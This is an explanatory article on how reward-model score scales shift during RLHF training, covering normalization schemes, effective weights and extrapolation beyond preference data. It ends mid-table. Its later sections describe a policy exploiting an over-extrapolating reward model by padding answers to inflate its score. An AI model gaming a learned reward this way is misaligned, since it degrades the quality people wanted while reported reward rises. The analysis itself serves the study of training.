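# Drift of reward model scales during policy optimization

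## What gives a reward model its scale, and why does it matter when rewards are added?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model toward qualities that are hard to state as a rule, such as helpfulness or a pleasant tone. People, or another AI model, look at pairs of outputs and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any output a single score. They then train the language model to write outputs that score well. Since developers usually want several qualities, they often train several reward models and have the language model maximize a weighted sum of the scores.

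A reward model's scores have no natural unit. One model might spread its scores between −1 and 1 and another between −20 and 20, and if the two were simply added, the second would almost entirely determine the total. The usual remedy is to rescale each reward using the average and spread of its scores on a sample of outputs. But that sample comes from the language model at one point in training, and the language model changes as training continues. Drift of reward model scales is the resulting change in those spreads, which changes how much each reward counts.

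### The training loop

The policy is the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The initial policy is the same model before reinforcement learning starts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard training loop. The policy samples outputs for a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The loop then repeats with new outputs from the adjusted policy.

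The size of a score affects the policy update through the advantage, which measures how much better an output scored than some baseline. Roughly, the optimizer finds the direction in parameter space that would make the output more likely and multiplies it by the advantage. The sign of the advantage determines whether the output becomes more or less likely, and its size determines how strong the update is.

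Most of this training uses one of two algorithms, which differ mainly in the baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an extra network to predict the score and uses the prediction as the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, uses no extra network. It samples several outputs for the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each output's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Both algorithms also limit how far one batch can move the policy by setting an output's gradient to zero once its probability has shifted beyond a narrow band in the desired direction.

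Both normally run with a penalty on distance from the initial policy. The full objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an output, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_0$ the initial policy. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own outputs: for each one, take the log of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the initial policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much that distance costs. The penalty exists because a learned reward is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy that pursues it for long enough reaches overoptimization, the stage at which the learned reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, add that the penalty keeps outputs diverse, where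 the policy might otherwise collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. It also limits how far the policy can wander from the outputs on which engineers measured their normalizing statistics. That brake is less common than it was. Many reasoning-focused training runs, as Lambert notes, now turn the KL penalty off entirely.

Scale matters even with a single reward. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) restates a standard result that the policy maximizing this objective is the initial policy with each output's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and renormalized. With $\beta = 1$, if one output scores a point higher than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other by about 2.7. If the reward is multiplied by ten, that factor becomes about 22,000. Dividing $\beta$ by ten has the same effect, so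 a designer who does not know the unit of the reward does not know how strong the penalty is.

### Where the unit comes from

Most reward models start as language models. Engineers add a small linear layer that turns the network's final internal state into one number, and then train the whole network on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. It takes the probability that a judge prefers output $y$ to output $y'$ to be $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimizes

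$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$$

averaged over pairs in which the judge preferred $y$.

This loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it. The added amount can also vary by prompt, because both outputs in a pair answer the same one. Wang and colleagues point out that adding any function of the prompt, $C(x)$, to the scores leaves the objective unchanged. A reward model might score every answer to a cooking question around 12 and every answer to a legal question around −3, and fit its training data exactly as well as a model that centred both at zero. Within one prompt, the scores can only shift together by the same amount, at least where some chain of comparisons connects every output to every other. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that if a Bradley-Terry score fits the judges' choice probabilities at all, it is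 unique up to an additive constant.

Doubling every score does change the loss, because it changes the predicted probabilities, and this gives the scores a unit. A gap of one point corresponds to a judge who picks the better output 73% of the time, a gap of two points to 88%, and a gap of four to 98%. Score gaps therefore measure how decisive the judges were. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes the convention behind this unit explicit. It derives Bradley-Terry from a more general model of noisy judgement by assuming, among other things, that the noise has a scale parameter of exactly 1. Choosing 10 instead would make every score ten times as large without changing any prediction.

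Suppose one reward model learned from comparisons of helpfulness, where judges faced close calls and agreed on the typical pair 75% of the time. A second learned from comparisons of formatting, where one output followed the template and the other plainly did not, and judges agreed 99% of the time. If both models fit their data well, the typical gap between the two outputs' rewards is 1.1 points in the first model and 4.6 in the second. The second model's gaps are about four times as wide because its pairs were easier to tell apart. They don't measure how much anyone cares about helpfulness or formatting, so a point in one model isn't equivalent to a point in the other.

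A reward model's scale also depends on when its training stops. The gradient on a pair of outputs includes a factor of $1 - \sigma(\Delta r)$ (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026), where $\Delta r$ is the preferred output's score minus the other's. The factor is close to 1 when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round, one half when it scores both outputs alike, and shrinks toward zero as the model grows confident in the right order. Because it never reaches zero, a wider gap always lowers the loss if every comparison has a clear and consistent winner, and the final spread of scores then depends on when training stops. Lambert describes a single pass over the data as common practice, to avoid overfitting. Two teams with the same comparisons and different stopping points could easily end up with different scales.

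The spread of a reward model's scores depends as much on the outputs being scored as on the scoring function. The reward scale that matters for training is the standard deviation of the scores over a given policy's outputs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies its square, the reward variance, for a single prompt. This variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two outputs drawn independently from the policy, so it measures how well the reward model separates the outputs that policy is likely to write. Multiplying the reward by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$. The paper proves that low variance means slow learning, however accurately the reward model ranks outputs. Its lower bound on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a set amount scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance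 to an eighth doubles the bound.

They show that the same reward model can induce high variance for one language model and low variance for another. They were considering how to choose a reward model for different starting models. But a policy after a thousand updates is also a different language model from the one that began the run, and the result gives no reason to expect the spread of rewards to stay the same during training.

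### What rescaling does to a sum

With one reward and no KL penalty, the unit would hardly matter, because multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change how the outputs rank. When rewards are added, rescaling just one of them can change the ranking. Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, and the designer adds a helpfulness reward and a brevity reward, each with a weight of 1.

| Output | Helpfulness | Brevity | Sum | Brevity × 10 | New sum |
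|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 8 | 9 |

The brevity reward ranks C above B above A in both versions, but the sum ranks A first before the rescaling and C first after it. The judges' preferences haven't changed, and both versions of the brevity model would test as equally accurate, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores.

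The rescaling changed the exchange rate between the two rewards, meaning how many raw points of one offset one raw point of the other. In the first sum, one point of helpfulness offsets one point of brevity. After the rescaling, it takes ten points of helpfulness to offset the same amount of brevity. An exchange rate can have odd consequences even when both rewards are in the same log-odds unit. Wang and colleagues compare an output that beats a reference answer 90% of the time on each of two qualities with one that wins 45% of the time on the first quality and 99% on the second. The raw scores add up to the same total, so training on the sum does not favour the balanced output. This problem comes from adding log-odds, not from the choice of unit.

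In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) quantify how scale determines each reward's influence on a sum. When two rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation of each one with the sum is its own standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. Their toy case has standard deviations of 1 and 5, which gives correlations of about 0.20 and 0.98, so an optimizer that follows the sum is following almost only the second reward. They prove the same for the GRPO advantage, which divides the sum by its standard deviation only after the rewards are added.

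The problem also occurs in real training runs. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines a score from voting among clusters of answers, which lies between 0 and 1, with a measure of the model's own certainty, whose size depends on the vocabulary. Adding the two before normalizing made the certainty term dominate the gradient at each token by roughly a factor of ten, and accuracy suffered. In image generation, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) also warns that simply summing rewards with different native scales makes the total unstable and hard to optimize. In both cases the mismatch existed from the start because the rewards had different units, and neither result shows a spread that changed during training.

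### Normalization, weights and drift

The standard repair is the z-score. Take a reward's scores on some set of outputs, subtract their mean $\mu$ and divide by their standard deviation $\sigma$ (here a spread, and no longer the sigmoid):

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

On that set, the normalized reward has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its ranking is unchanged. In the example above, A, B and C get helpfulness z-scores of 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and brevity z-scores of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Multiplying the brevity reward by ten before normalization doesn't change these scores. The three outputs tie if the weights are equal; otherwise, the ranking follows whichever quality the designer weights more heavily, which is presumably what the designer wanted.

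The coefficient on a normalized reward is its nominal weight, which is meaningful only relative to the units of the other terms. Published recipes do not always put all the terms in the same units. For example, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) z-scores two bonus rewards within each batch and gives each a weight of up to 0.1, but its formula adds them to a main quality score that is not z-scored. At full weight, raising a bonus by one standard deviation adds as much reward as raising the raw quality score by 0.1 points. How large a change in quality that is depends on how widely the quality scores are spread.

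*Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026), which deals with choosing among generated clips, reviews several other ways to put rewards on a common scale. Replacing scores with ranks removes the scale problem but discards the size of the differences. Rescaling each reward to run from 0 to 1 lets a single outlier compress all the other values into a narrow range. According to the paper, z-scores typically rely on statistics computed in advance and may not hold up when the distribution shifts.

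The result of normalization therefore depends on which outputs are used to compute the mean and standard deviation. Frozen normalization computes them once, usually on outputs of the initial policy, and keeps them for the whole run. Running normalization updates them during training; Shen and colleagues, for example, divide rewards by a running standard deviation in PPO. Group normalization computes them from the several outputs sampled for one prompt. Because of the free constant $C(x)$, statistics pooled over many prompts also include arbitrary differences between prompts. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt and the constants have a standard deviation of 2 across prompts, the pooled standard deviation is about 2.24. Dividing by it gives rewards less than half the intended spread among answers to the same prompt. Group normalization removes the constants, because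 every output in a group shares the same one.

Two other methods act on individual scores. Clipping replaces any score beyond a fixed limit with that limit. Bounding passes each score through a function, such as the sigmoid, whose output stays within a fixed range.

Drift is a change in the spread of a reward model's scores that occurs because the policy's outputs change. The reward model's parameters stay fixed, so the same output to the same prompt gets the same score throughout training. (Some developers retrain their reward models partway through, which changes the function itself and is a separate matter.) Suppose a reward model gives −2 to answers with an invented citation and +2 to answers without one. If the initial policy invents citations half the time, the standard deviation of the scores is 2. Once training has reduced the rate to 2%, the standard deviation is 0.56.

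A reward's effective weight measures its current influence on the update. It is the nominal weight times the reward's current standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation used to normalize it. Under frozen normalization, with a nominal weight of 1, the citation reward's effective weight falls from 1 to 0.28. This is partly a sign of success, because few invented citations are left to penalize. But any other reward whose spread has held steady now has more than three times the citation reward's influence, even though the designer gave them equal nominal weights.

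## How do the weights shift when normalization uses statistics from the initial policy?

The citation reward lost most of its influence because its divisor stayed at 2 while its spread fell to 0.56. This can happen to any reward under frozen normalization, because dividing by the initial spreads corrects for initial differences between them but not for later changes.

### Where the practice comes from

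Normalizing rewards with statistics from the initial policy dates from OpenAI's early RLHF experiments. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarize articles. Before training the policy, they rescaled the reward model so that its scores had mean 0 and variance 1 over the initial policy's outputs.

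Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reconstruction of OpenAI's code, lays out the steps. The reward model carries two extra numbers, a gain $g$ and a bias $b$, and reports $g\,r + b$ in place of the raw score $r$. The code sets $g = 1$ and $b = 0$, samples prompts from the task's dataset, has the pretrained language model answer them, and scores the answers. From the mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ of those scores it computes

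$$g = \frac{1}{\sigma_0}, \qquad b = -\frac{\mu_0}{\sigma_0}.$$

If the scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 4, the gain is 0.25 and the bias is −0.75, so a raw score of 7 becomes 1. The code normalizes the scores this way both before and after it trains the reward model. The language model that writes the answers never changes.

Ziegler and colleagues normalized the reward model to "keep the scale of the reward model consistent across training". In some runs, they collected new human judgements as the policy improved and retrained the reward model 19 more times, each time starting with a new random output layer. The raw reward scale could have changed sharply at each retraining, and normalizing on a fixed language model's outputs prevents that. It can't keep the spread of rewards constant over the policy's own outputs, because the calculation doesn't use them.

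A known unit also makes the other constants in the objective interpretable. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed score of −1 to any story continuation that lacked a full stop in the right place. On the normalized scale, that is one standard deviation below the initial policy's average. But if training raises the typical continuation's score to +3, a missing full stop lowers the score by four units instead of one. So even in this early design, with a single learned reward, the relative strength of two terms could change during training while the constants stayed fixed.

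Two later OpenAI papers fixed only the offset. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) shifted the reward model so that the human-written summaries in its dataset scored 0 on average. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, did the same with labelers' demonstrations, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the reward model's loss. Neither paper describes dividing by a standard deviation, so the reward apparently kept its log-odds unit. InstructGPT's full objective also had a KL penalty and a term that kept the model good at predicting ordinary text, and the reward's unit set its strength relative to both.

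Unlike these projects, *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) had to balance one learned reward against another, although it used agents in small grids rather than language models. It learned a reward and an imitation policy from each expert's demonstrations, then divided each reward once by the absolute value of its imitation policy's average return (the total reward over an episode, with later rewards discounted). This is a looser kind of frozen normalization. The divisor is an average rather than a spread, so two rewards with average returns of 10 get the same divisor even if one varies by 1 from episode to episode and the other by 5. It also comes from the imitation policies rather than the initial policy. This mattered less because the method learns the weights from an expert's choices instead of having a designer set them.

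Ichihara and colleagues tested frozen statistics on language models in a side experiment. They estimated the mean and variance of a translation-accuracy score and a readability score on 2021 data from WMT, an annual machine-translation competition, and held them fixed. Training did not improve one score at the expense of the other, and the result was only slightly worse than with their own method, which recomputes the statistics for every group of outputs. They concluded that a reasonable scale matters more than normalizing per group. So the initial mismatch between the scores' spreads was probably the larger problem in that task, and any drift that occurred did no visible damage. The experiment covered only two scores in one translation task, so it is weak evidence about other settings.

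Later work often kept the z-score but computed the mean and variance from a different sample. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) cites Ziegler and colleagues for normalized rewards but describes taking these statistics from each batch of the current policy's outputs. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) also normalizes batch by batch. When there are several rewards, initial-policy statistics and batch statistics hold different things constant.

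### From spread to influence

Let $w_i$ be the nominal weight of reward $i$, and let $\mu_{i,0}$ and $\sigma_{i,0}$ be its frozen mean and standard deviation. The policy trains on

$$S = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{r_i - \mu_{i,0}}{\sigma_{i,0}}.$$

To get an advantage, subtract the current average of $S$. The frozen means cancel, which is why a fixed offset like InstructGPT's has no bearing on the balance between rewards. If the current mean and standard deviation of reward $i$ are $\mu_{i,t}$ and $\sigma_{i,t}$, the advantage is

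$$A = \sum_i \underbrace{w_i\,\frac{\sigma_{i,t}}{\sigma_{i,0}}}_{\text{effective weight}}\;\underbrace{\frac{r_i - \mu_{i,t}}{\sigma_{i,t}}}_{\text{current z-score}}.$$

Each current z-score has a standard deviation of 1 over the current policy's outputs, so the terms differ in scale only through their effective weights. At the start, $\sigma_{i,t} = \sigma_{i,0}$ and each effective weight equals its nominal weight. Afterwards, the effective weight changes in proportion to the reward's standard deviation $\sigma_{i,t}$.

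GRPO also divides the summed advantage by its standard deviation, which multiplies every effective weight by the same factor without changing their ratios. When the spread of one reward narrows, this division rescales the total to a standard deviation of 1, so the other rewards have more influence on the policy. Without the division, the narrowing reward's influence would shrink and the influence of the others would stay the same.

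Effective weights ignore any overlap between the rewards. The correlation of one reward with the sum takes it into account. Write $R_i$ for reward $i$ after normalizing and weighting, so that its current standard deviation $\sigma_{R_i}$ is the effective weight. The covariance of $R_i$ with the sum is its own variance plus its covariances with the other terms, and dividing by the two standard deviations gives

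$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, S) = \frac{\sigma_{R_i}^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{Cov}(R_i, R_j)}{\sigma_{R_i}\,\sigma_S}.$$

This is Theorem 1 of Ichihara and colleagues, which assumes very large groups; the ratio of standard deviations given earlier is its special case for uncorrelated rewards. In a group of eight outputs, the formula still holds, but with the group's own variances and covariances, which fluctuate from prompt to prompt. They prove an equivalent formula for Dr. GRPO, which skips the division by the standard deviation. Skipping that step offers no protection, because dividing one quantity by a positive number doesn't change its correlation with another.

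Suppose two uncorrelated rewards, A and B, have equal nominal weights and both start with a standard deviation of 1. Later in training, A's standard deviation has fallen to 0.3 and B's has risen to 2.0.

| | Start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Effective weight of A | 1 | 0.3 |
| Effective weight of B | 1 | 2.0 |
| Standard deviation of the sum | 1.41 | 2.02 |
| Correlation of A with the sum | 0.71 | 0.15 |
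| Correlation of B with the sum | 0.71 | 0.99 |

The designer's weights are both still 1, but A now accounts for about 2% of the variance in the sum, so an optimizer that maximizes the sum is maximizing B almost exclusively.

If A and B conflict, the outcome is worse for A. Suppose their correlation is −0.3 throughout. At the start, A's correlation with the sum is 0.59, so outputs that do well overall tend to do well on A. Later it is −0.16, and the optimizer favours outputs that do badly on A, even though A has a positive weight. With two rewards, the sign flips once their correlation falls below $-\sigma_{R_A}/\sigma_{R_B}$, which is −0.15 at the later stage. This can't happen while the effective weights are equal, because the threshold is then −1 and no correlation is lower. Mild conflicts like this are not unusual. Ichihara and colleagues tracked the correlation between their accuracy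 and readability scores during training and found it negative, though weakening.

By contrast, a positive correlation between A and B makes A seem more influential than it is. If the correlation is +0.3, A's later correlation with the sum is 0.43, which is high for a reward with so little weight, but most of it comes from B. The policy improves on A as a by-product of pursuing B, and will stop doing so where pursuing B no longer improves A. A team that monitors drift would benefit from logging the effective weights as well as the correlations.

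### Why the spreads move

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes the change in the policy's outputs as a shift in the environment, because in RLHF the environment's distribution and the policy's output distribution are the same. The spread of scores can therefore change during training. Whether it grows or shrinks depends on the shape of the score distribution, as an idealized version of training shows.

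Recall that the best policy under a KL penalty is the initial policy with each output's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Replace $1/\beta$ by a dial $t$ that starts at zero:

$$\pi_t(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{t\,r(x,y)}}{Z_t(x)},$$

where $Z_t(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is exponential tilting. Turning the dial up moves the policy through the optima for weaker and weaker penalties. A learner that could set the probability of every output separately, and at each step multiplied it by a small power of $e^{r}$, would follow this path exactly. Real training follows it loosely, because a network can't change one output's probability without changing others and sees only a few samples per prompt.

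Differentiating the formula shows that each probability changes at the rate $\pi_t\,(r - m_t)$, where $m_t$ is the current mean reward. It follows that the average of any quantity $f$ changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_t[f] = \mathrm{Cov}_t(f, r).$$

Put $f = r$, and the mean reward rises at a rate equal to the variance. Put $f = (r - m_t)^2$, and

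$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{Var}_t(r) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[(r - m_t)^3\big].$$

The mean $m_t$ also changes, but its contribution is proportional to the average of $r - m_t$, which is zero. The right-hand side is the third central moment, the average cubed deviation from the mean. Cubing keeps the sign and gives large deviations more weight, so the result is positive when the scores have a long upper tail and negative when they have a long lower tail.

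A Gaussian score distribution is symmetric and stays Gaussian under tilting. Its mean rises by $t\sigma^2$ but its spread doesn't change, so the divisor computed from the initial policy remains correct. If the reward is right-skewed, most outputs score near the bottom and a few score very high. Training makes those few more common, so the spread grows before most scores are high. The spread shrinks when the reward is left-skewed. A typical example is a safety score on which nearly every answer does well and a few do terribly, so little variation is left once training removes those few.

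The standard deviation of a pass/fail reward can grow or shrink during training. With a pass rate of $p$, scores of 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and a third central moment of $p(1-p)(1-2p)$, which is positive below a pass rate of one half and negative above it. If the initial policy passes a check half the time, the standard deviation starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.22 when the pass rate reaches 95%, so under frozen statistics the check's effective weight drops to 0.44 of its nominal value. If the initial policy passes a harder check only 5% of the time, the standard deviation starts at 0.22. The effective weight of that check climbs to 2.3 times its nominal value as the pass rate approaches one half, then returns to the nominal value at 95%. Which of two checks with equal nominal weights has more influence can therefore change during training because the policy learns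 one before the other.

When the policy trains on a sum of rewards, the exponent contains the whole sum. If the rewards are independent under the initial policy, the exponential splits into separate factors, and each reward changes as it would if it were the only one. The table below shows three such rewards, each with a nominal weight of 1 and an initial standard deviation of 1. The first is Gaussian, the second has an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, and the third is a pass/fail check that half of the initial outputs pass.

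| Tilt $t$ | Gaussian | Long upper tail | Pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 5 | 0.75 |

These are effective weights. By $t = 0.8$, a little training has raised the Gaussian reward by 0.8 of a standard deviation and the pass rate from 50% to 83%, but the long-tailed reward's correlation with the sum has risen from 0.58 to 0.97. The exponential distribution is an extreme choice, since its tail has no end and its spread becomes infinite at $t = 1$. Any reward with a maximum score eventually narrows as outputs cluster just below that maximum, though the widening before then may last for the whole run.

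If the rewards are not independent, a reward's variance changes at a rate equal to the covariance between its squared distance from its own mean and the summed score. The variance therefore grows when outputs that score very high or very low on that reward tend to have high summed scores. Suppose the most helpful answers either follow a formatting template perfectly or abandon it. Training for helpfulness then produces more of both, and the variance of the formatting reward grows even though the policy may be no better at formatting. So a reward's effective weight can shift because of what the other rewards select for.

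### Does a fixed objective need fixing?

There is a serious case that none of this is a defect. Frozen statistics turn the several rewards into one fixed function of the output. Zhou, Liu and colleagues, in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, write the standard multi-reward objective as the expected weighted sum minus a KL penalty, whose optimum is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big).$$

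Substituting frozen z-scores for the $r_i$ changes the coefficients to $w_i/\sigma_{i,0}$ and adds a constant that cancels, so no current standard deviation appears. Zhou and colleagues aim for this optimum without reinforcement learning by fitting the policy directly to a fixed set of human comparisons, a procedure that does not use the spread of the current policy's scores. On this view, an effective weight describes how the policy moves toward the optimum. A reward whose scores have narrowed has less influence because there is less left to gain from it.

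For pass/fail rewards, the argument is largely right. The citation reward gave −2 or +2 and had a frozen divisor of 2, so an invented citation lowers the normalized reward by two units throughout training. As invented citations become rare, the reward's spread shrinks and its influence fades, but both recover if invented citations become common again.

When a reward's standard deviation grows during optimization, that reward outweighs a fixed penalty from another reward more often. Suppose an invented citation lowers an answer's score by two units, and a second reward, Gaussian and independent of the citations, is added to that score. Compare one answer that has an invented citation with one that doesn't. If the second reward has a standard deviation of 1, the answer with the invented citation gets the higher total about 8% of the time, because it needs a lead of more than two units on the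 second reward. If the standard deviation is 2, it gets the higher total 24% of the time, even though the penalty is still two units. If a point of the second reward is worth as much among the current policy's outputs as it was among the initial policy's, the policy is right to accept the penalty in exchange for a large enough gain in the second reward.

A designer who normalizes two rewards and gives each a weight of 1 is usually asking for equal influence at the initial spreads. The resulting trade-off between the rewards therefore depends on the starting model. If the initial policy invents citations half the time, the frozen divisor is 2 and each invention lowers the normalized reward by 2 units. If a better initial policy invents them 5% of the time, the divisor is 0.87, so with the same reward model and nominal weight, each invention lowers the normalized reward by 4.6 units. Both runs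 have a fixed objective with a well-defined optimum, but the objectives differ in a way the designer didn't choose.

Peschl and colleagues learn the weights from an expert's preferences. Their method shows the expert pairs of the agent's recent trajectories and updates a probability distribution over the weights according to which trajectory the expert prefers, using the same Bradley-Terry model that trains reward models. In one of their environments, 25 such questions were enough to settle on a trade-off between rescuing people and putting out a fire. They normalize the rewards because, if rewards were very large, a single answer could rule out most of the possible weights. Weights learned this way represent how much of one reward the expert would give up for another, so holding the statistics fixed is correct as long as the expert's willingness to trade is the same everywhere. The case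 for fixed statistics is much weaker when someone chose two equal weights because they had no better numbers.

The second difficulty is that training usually ends well short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues could check this on one task because its reward was a known sentiment classifier, which let them estimate the optimal policy by reweighting many samples from the initial model. After 2 million sampled continuations, as in their main experiments, a 124-million-parameter policy still fell significantly short of the optimum at the same KL divergence. Much longer training largely closed the gap. They could not estimate the optimum by sampling at larger divergences.

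Ziegler and colleagues set the penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit posts, with a reward whose standard deviation was 1. At the optimum for $\beta = 0.03$, a one-point advantage in reward over another output multiplies an output's relative probability by about 300 trillion. If the scores for a prompt were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the average at the optimum would be 10 standard deviations above the initial average for news summaries and 33 for Reddit posts. No initial policy would produce such outputs in any feasible number of samples, so the optimum is a poor guide to the policy that a real run produces.

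If a learner followed the tilting path exactly, stopping halfway would give it the optimal policy for a penalty twice as strong, with the exchange rate between the rewards unchanged. An actual optimizer has to estimate which changes help from a limited number of scored outputs, and each reward adds noise to the others. In the example where the standard deviations went to 0.3 and 2.0, detecting which changes raise reward A takes roughly 44 times as many samples as it did when the spreads were equal, because the variance of B relative to A has grown by that factor. A run with a fixed budget will learn to raise B and may barely learn to raise A. The effective weights then affect the final policy as well as the path to it.

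The objection also assumes that the penalty is fixed. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ by up to 2% at each step in their style experiments to hold the KL divergence near a target. These adjustments don't change the trade-off between rewards, but each one moves the optimum. Many reasoning runs that Lambert describes drop the penalty, so the optimum is whatever output scores highest on the sum. With learned rewards, few developers want to reach that optimum because of overoptimization, so the policy they ship depends on the path training took and when it stopped.

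### Exchange rate or influence

With frozen statistics, one raw point of reward A offsets

$$\frac{w_A/\sigma_{A,0}}{w_B/\sigma_{B,0}}$$

raw points of reward B. Every number in that expression is a constant, so the exchange rate can't drift. If engineers instead divide by the current standard deviations, the effective weights always equal the nominal ones, but the exchange rate becomes

$$\frac{w_A/\sigma_{A,t}}{w_B/\sigma_{B,t}},$$

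which moves whenever the spreads move by different proportions. The earlier example, with spreads of 1 and 1 that become 0.3 and 2.0, gives these figures:

| | Start | Later, frozen statistics | Later, updated statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw points of B that offset one raw point of A | 1 | 1 | 6.7 |
| Effective weight of A divided by that of B | 1 | 0.15 | 1 |

Frozen statistics keep the exchange rate constant but let the relative influence change, while updated statistics do the reverse. Both quantities stay constant only if the ratio $\sigma_{A,t}/\sigma_{B,t}$ stays at its initial value. If both spreads halve, for example, neither quantity changes under either method. Frozen statistics would then halve the strength of the combined reward relative to the KL penalty, and updated ones would preserve it.

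What should stay constant during training depends on what the designer meant by the weights. If the designer meant that an invented citation is as bad as losing two points of helpfulness, frozen statistics preserve that trade-off however rare invented citations become. Updated statistics would raise the penalty for each one from 2 units to about 7 by the time the rate had fallen to 2%. If the designer instead wanted both qualities to keep influencing the update, frozen statistics ensure this only at the beginning.

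The ratio of spreads is unlikely to stay constant, because it can vary across types of text even before training. Ichihara and colleagues tabulated two translation scores by type of text. For English-to-Japanese translations by a small Llama model, the readability score's standard deviation was 3.4 times that of the accuracy score on transcribed speech and 2.4 times on social-media posts. With one frozen pair of statistics for all texts, readability would carry about 40% more weight relative to accuracy on the speech than on the posts. Ichihara and colleagues warn that fixed statistics may make learning unstable across such domains.

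## Can one reward model dominate when outputs leave its training data?

In the examples so far, the spreads changed, but the reward models still measured what the judges intended. Training can also push the policy toward outputs unlike any that the judges compared. The reward model still scores those outputs, but no preference data limits how high the scores can be. If one reward model gives them high scores, its reward can dominate the sum.

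### Scores with no comparisons behind them

A reward model ends in a linear layer, $r = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the network's final internal state and $w$ and $b$ are learned parameters. This formula does not cap the score. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) note that a network with a limited context window has only finitely many possible inputs, so its scores are technically bounded. The bound may still lie far above any score in the training data.

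The training comparisons fix the unit of the reward model's score only for outputs similar to those compared, and the model extrapolates for the rest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may score longer answers higher at any length, even where extra words no longer help.

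Suppose a thoroughness reward model is trained on answers of up to about 300 words. Its score is 0 at 150 words and rises by one point per 100 words, so a 300-word answer scores 1.5. If the network extrapolates this line, an answer padded to 1,350 words scores 12. If scores are read as log-odds, the 10.5-point gap implies that judges would prefer the padded answer to the 300-word one by about 36,000 to 1, although no judge ever compared such a pair.

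Beyond 300 words, a network's scores might continue along the line, level off, or fall. But the policy is trained to produce outputs that score well, so it learns to favor outputs the reward model scores too high and avoid those it scores too low. After enough training, overestimated outputs are overrepresented in what the policy writes.

### One extrapolated score in a sum

Suppose an accuracy reward and the thoroughness reward are added with equal weights, and frozen normalization has given each a standard deviation of 1 over the initial policy's outputs. A good 300-word answer scores 1.5 on both, for a total of 3. The padded answer scores −2 on accuracy and 12 on thoroughness, so it receives a higher total of 10.

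The designer can reverse this result by giving accuracy more than three times the weight of thoroughness, but this distorts the choice among ordinary answers, for which equal weights worked as intended. That weight also stops being enough if the policy pads the answer to 2,400 words while accuracy stays at −2. Thoroughness then reaches 22.5, and accuracy needs more than six times the weight of thoroughness.

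A KL penalty slows this but doesn't prevent it. With $\beta = 1$, the seven-point advantage multiplies the padded answer's odds against the good one by $e^7$, or about 1,100. If the initial policy wrote the padded answer once for every million good ones, the optimal policy writes it about once for every 900. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{70}$, and the optimal policy chooses the padded answer over the good one essentially every time.

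A few outputs outside a reward model's training data are enough to change the reward scales. Suppose ordinary answers average 1.5 on both rewards, while padded answers average −2 on the first and 12 on the second. Within each group, both rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated.

| Share of padded answers | Effective weight of accuracy | Effective weight of thoroughness | Correlation of accuracy with the sum |
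|---|---|---|---|
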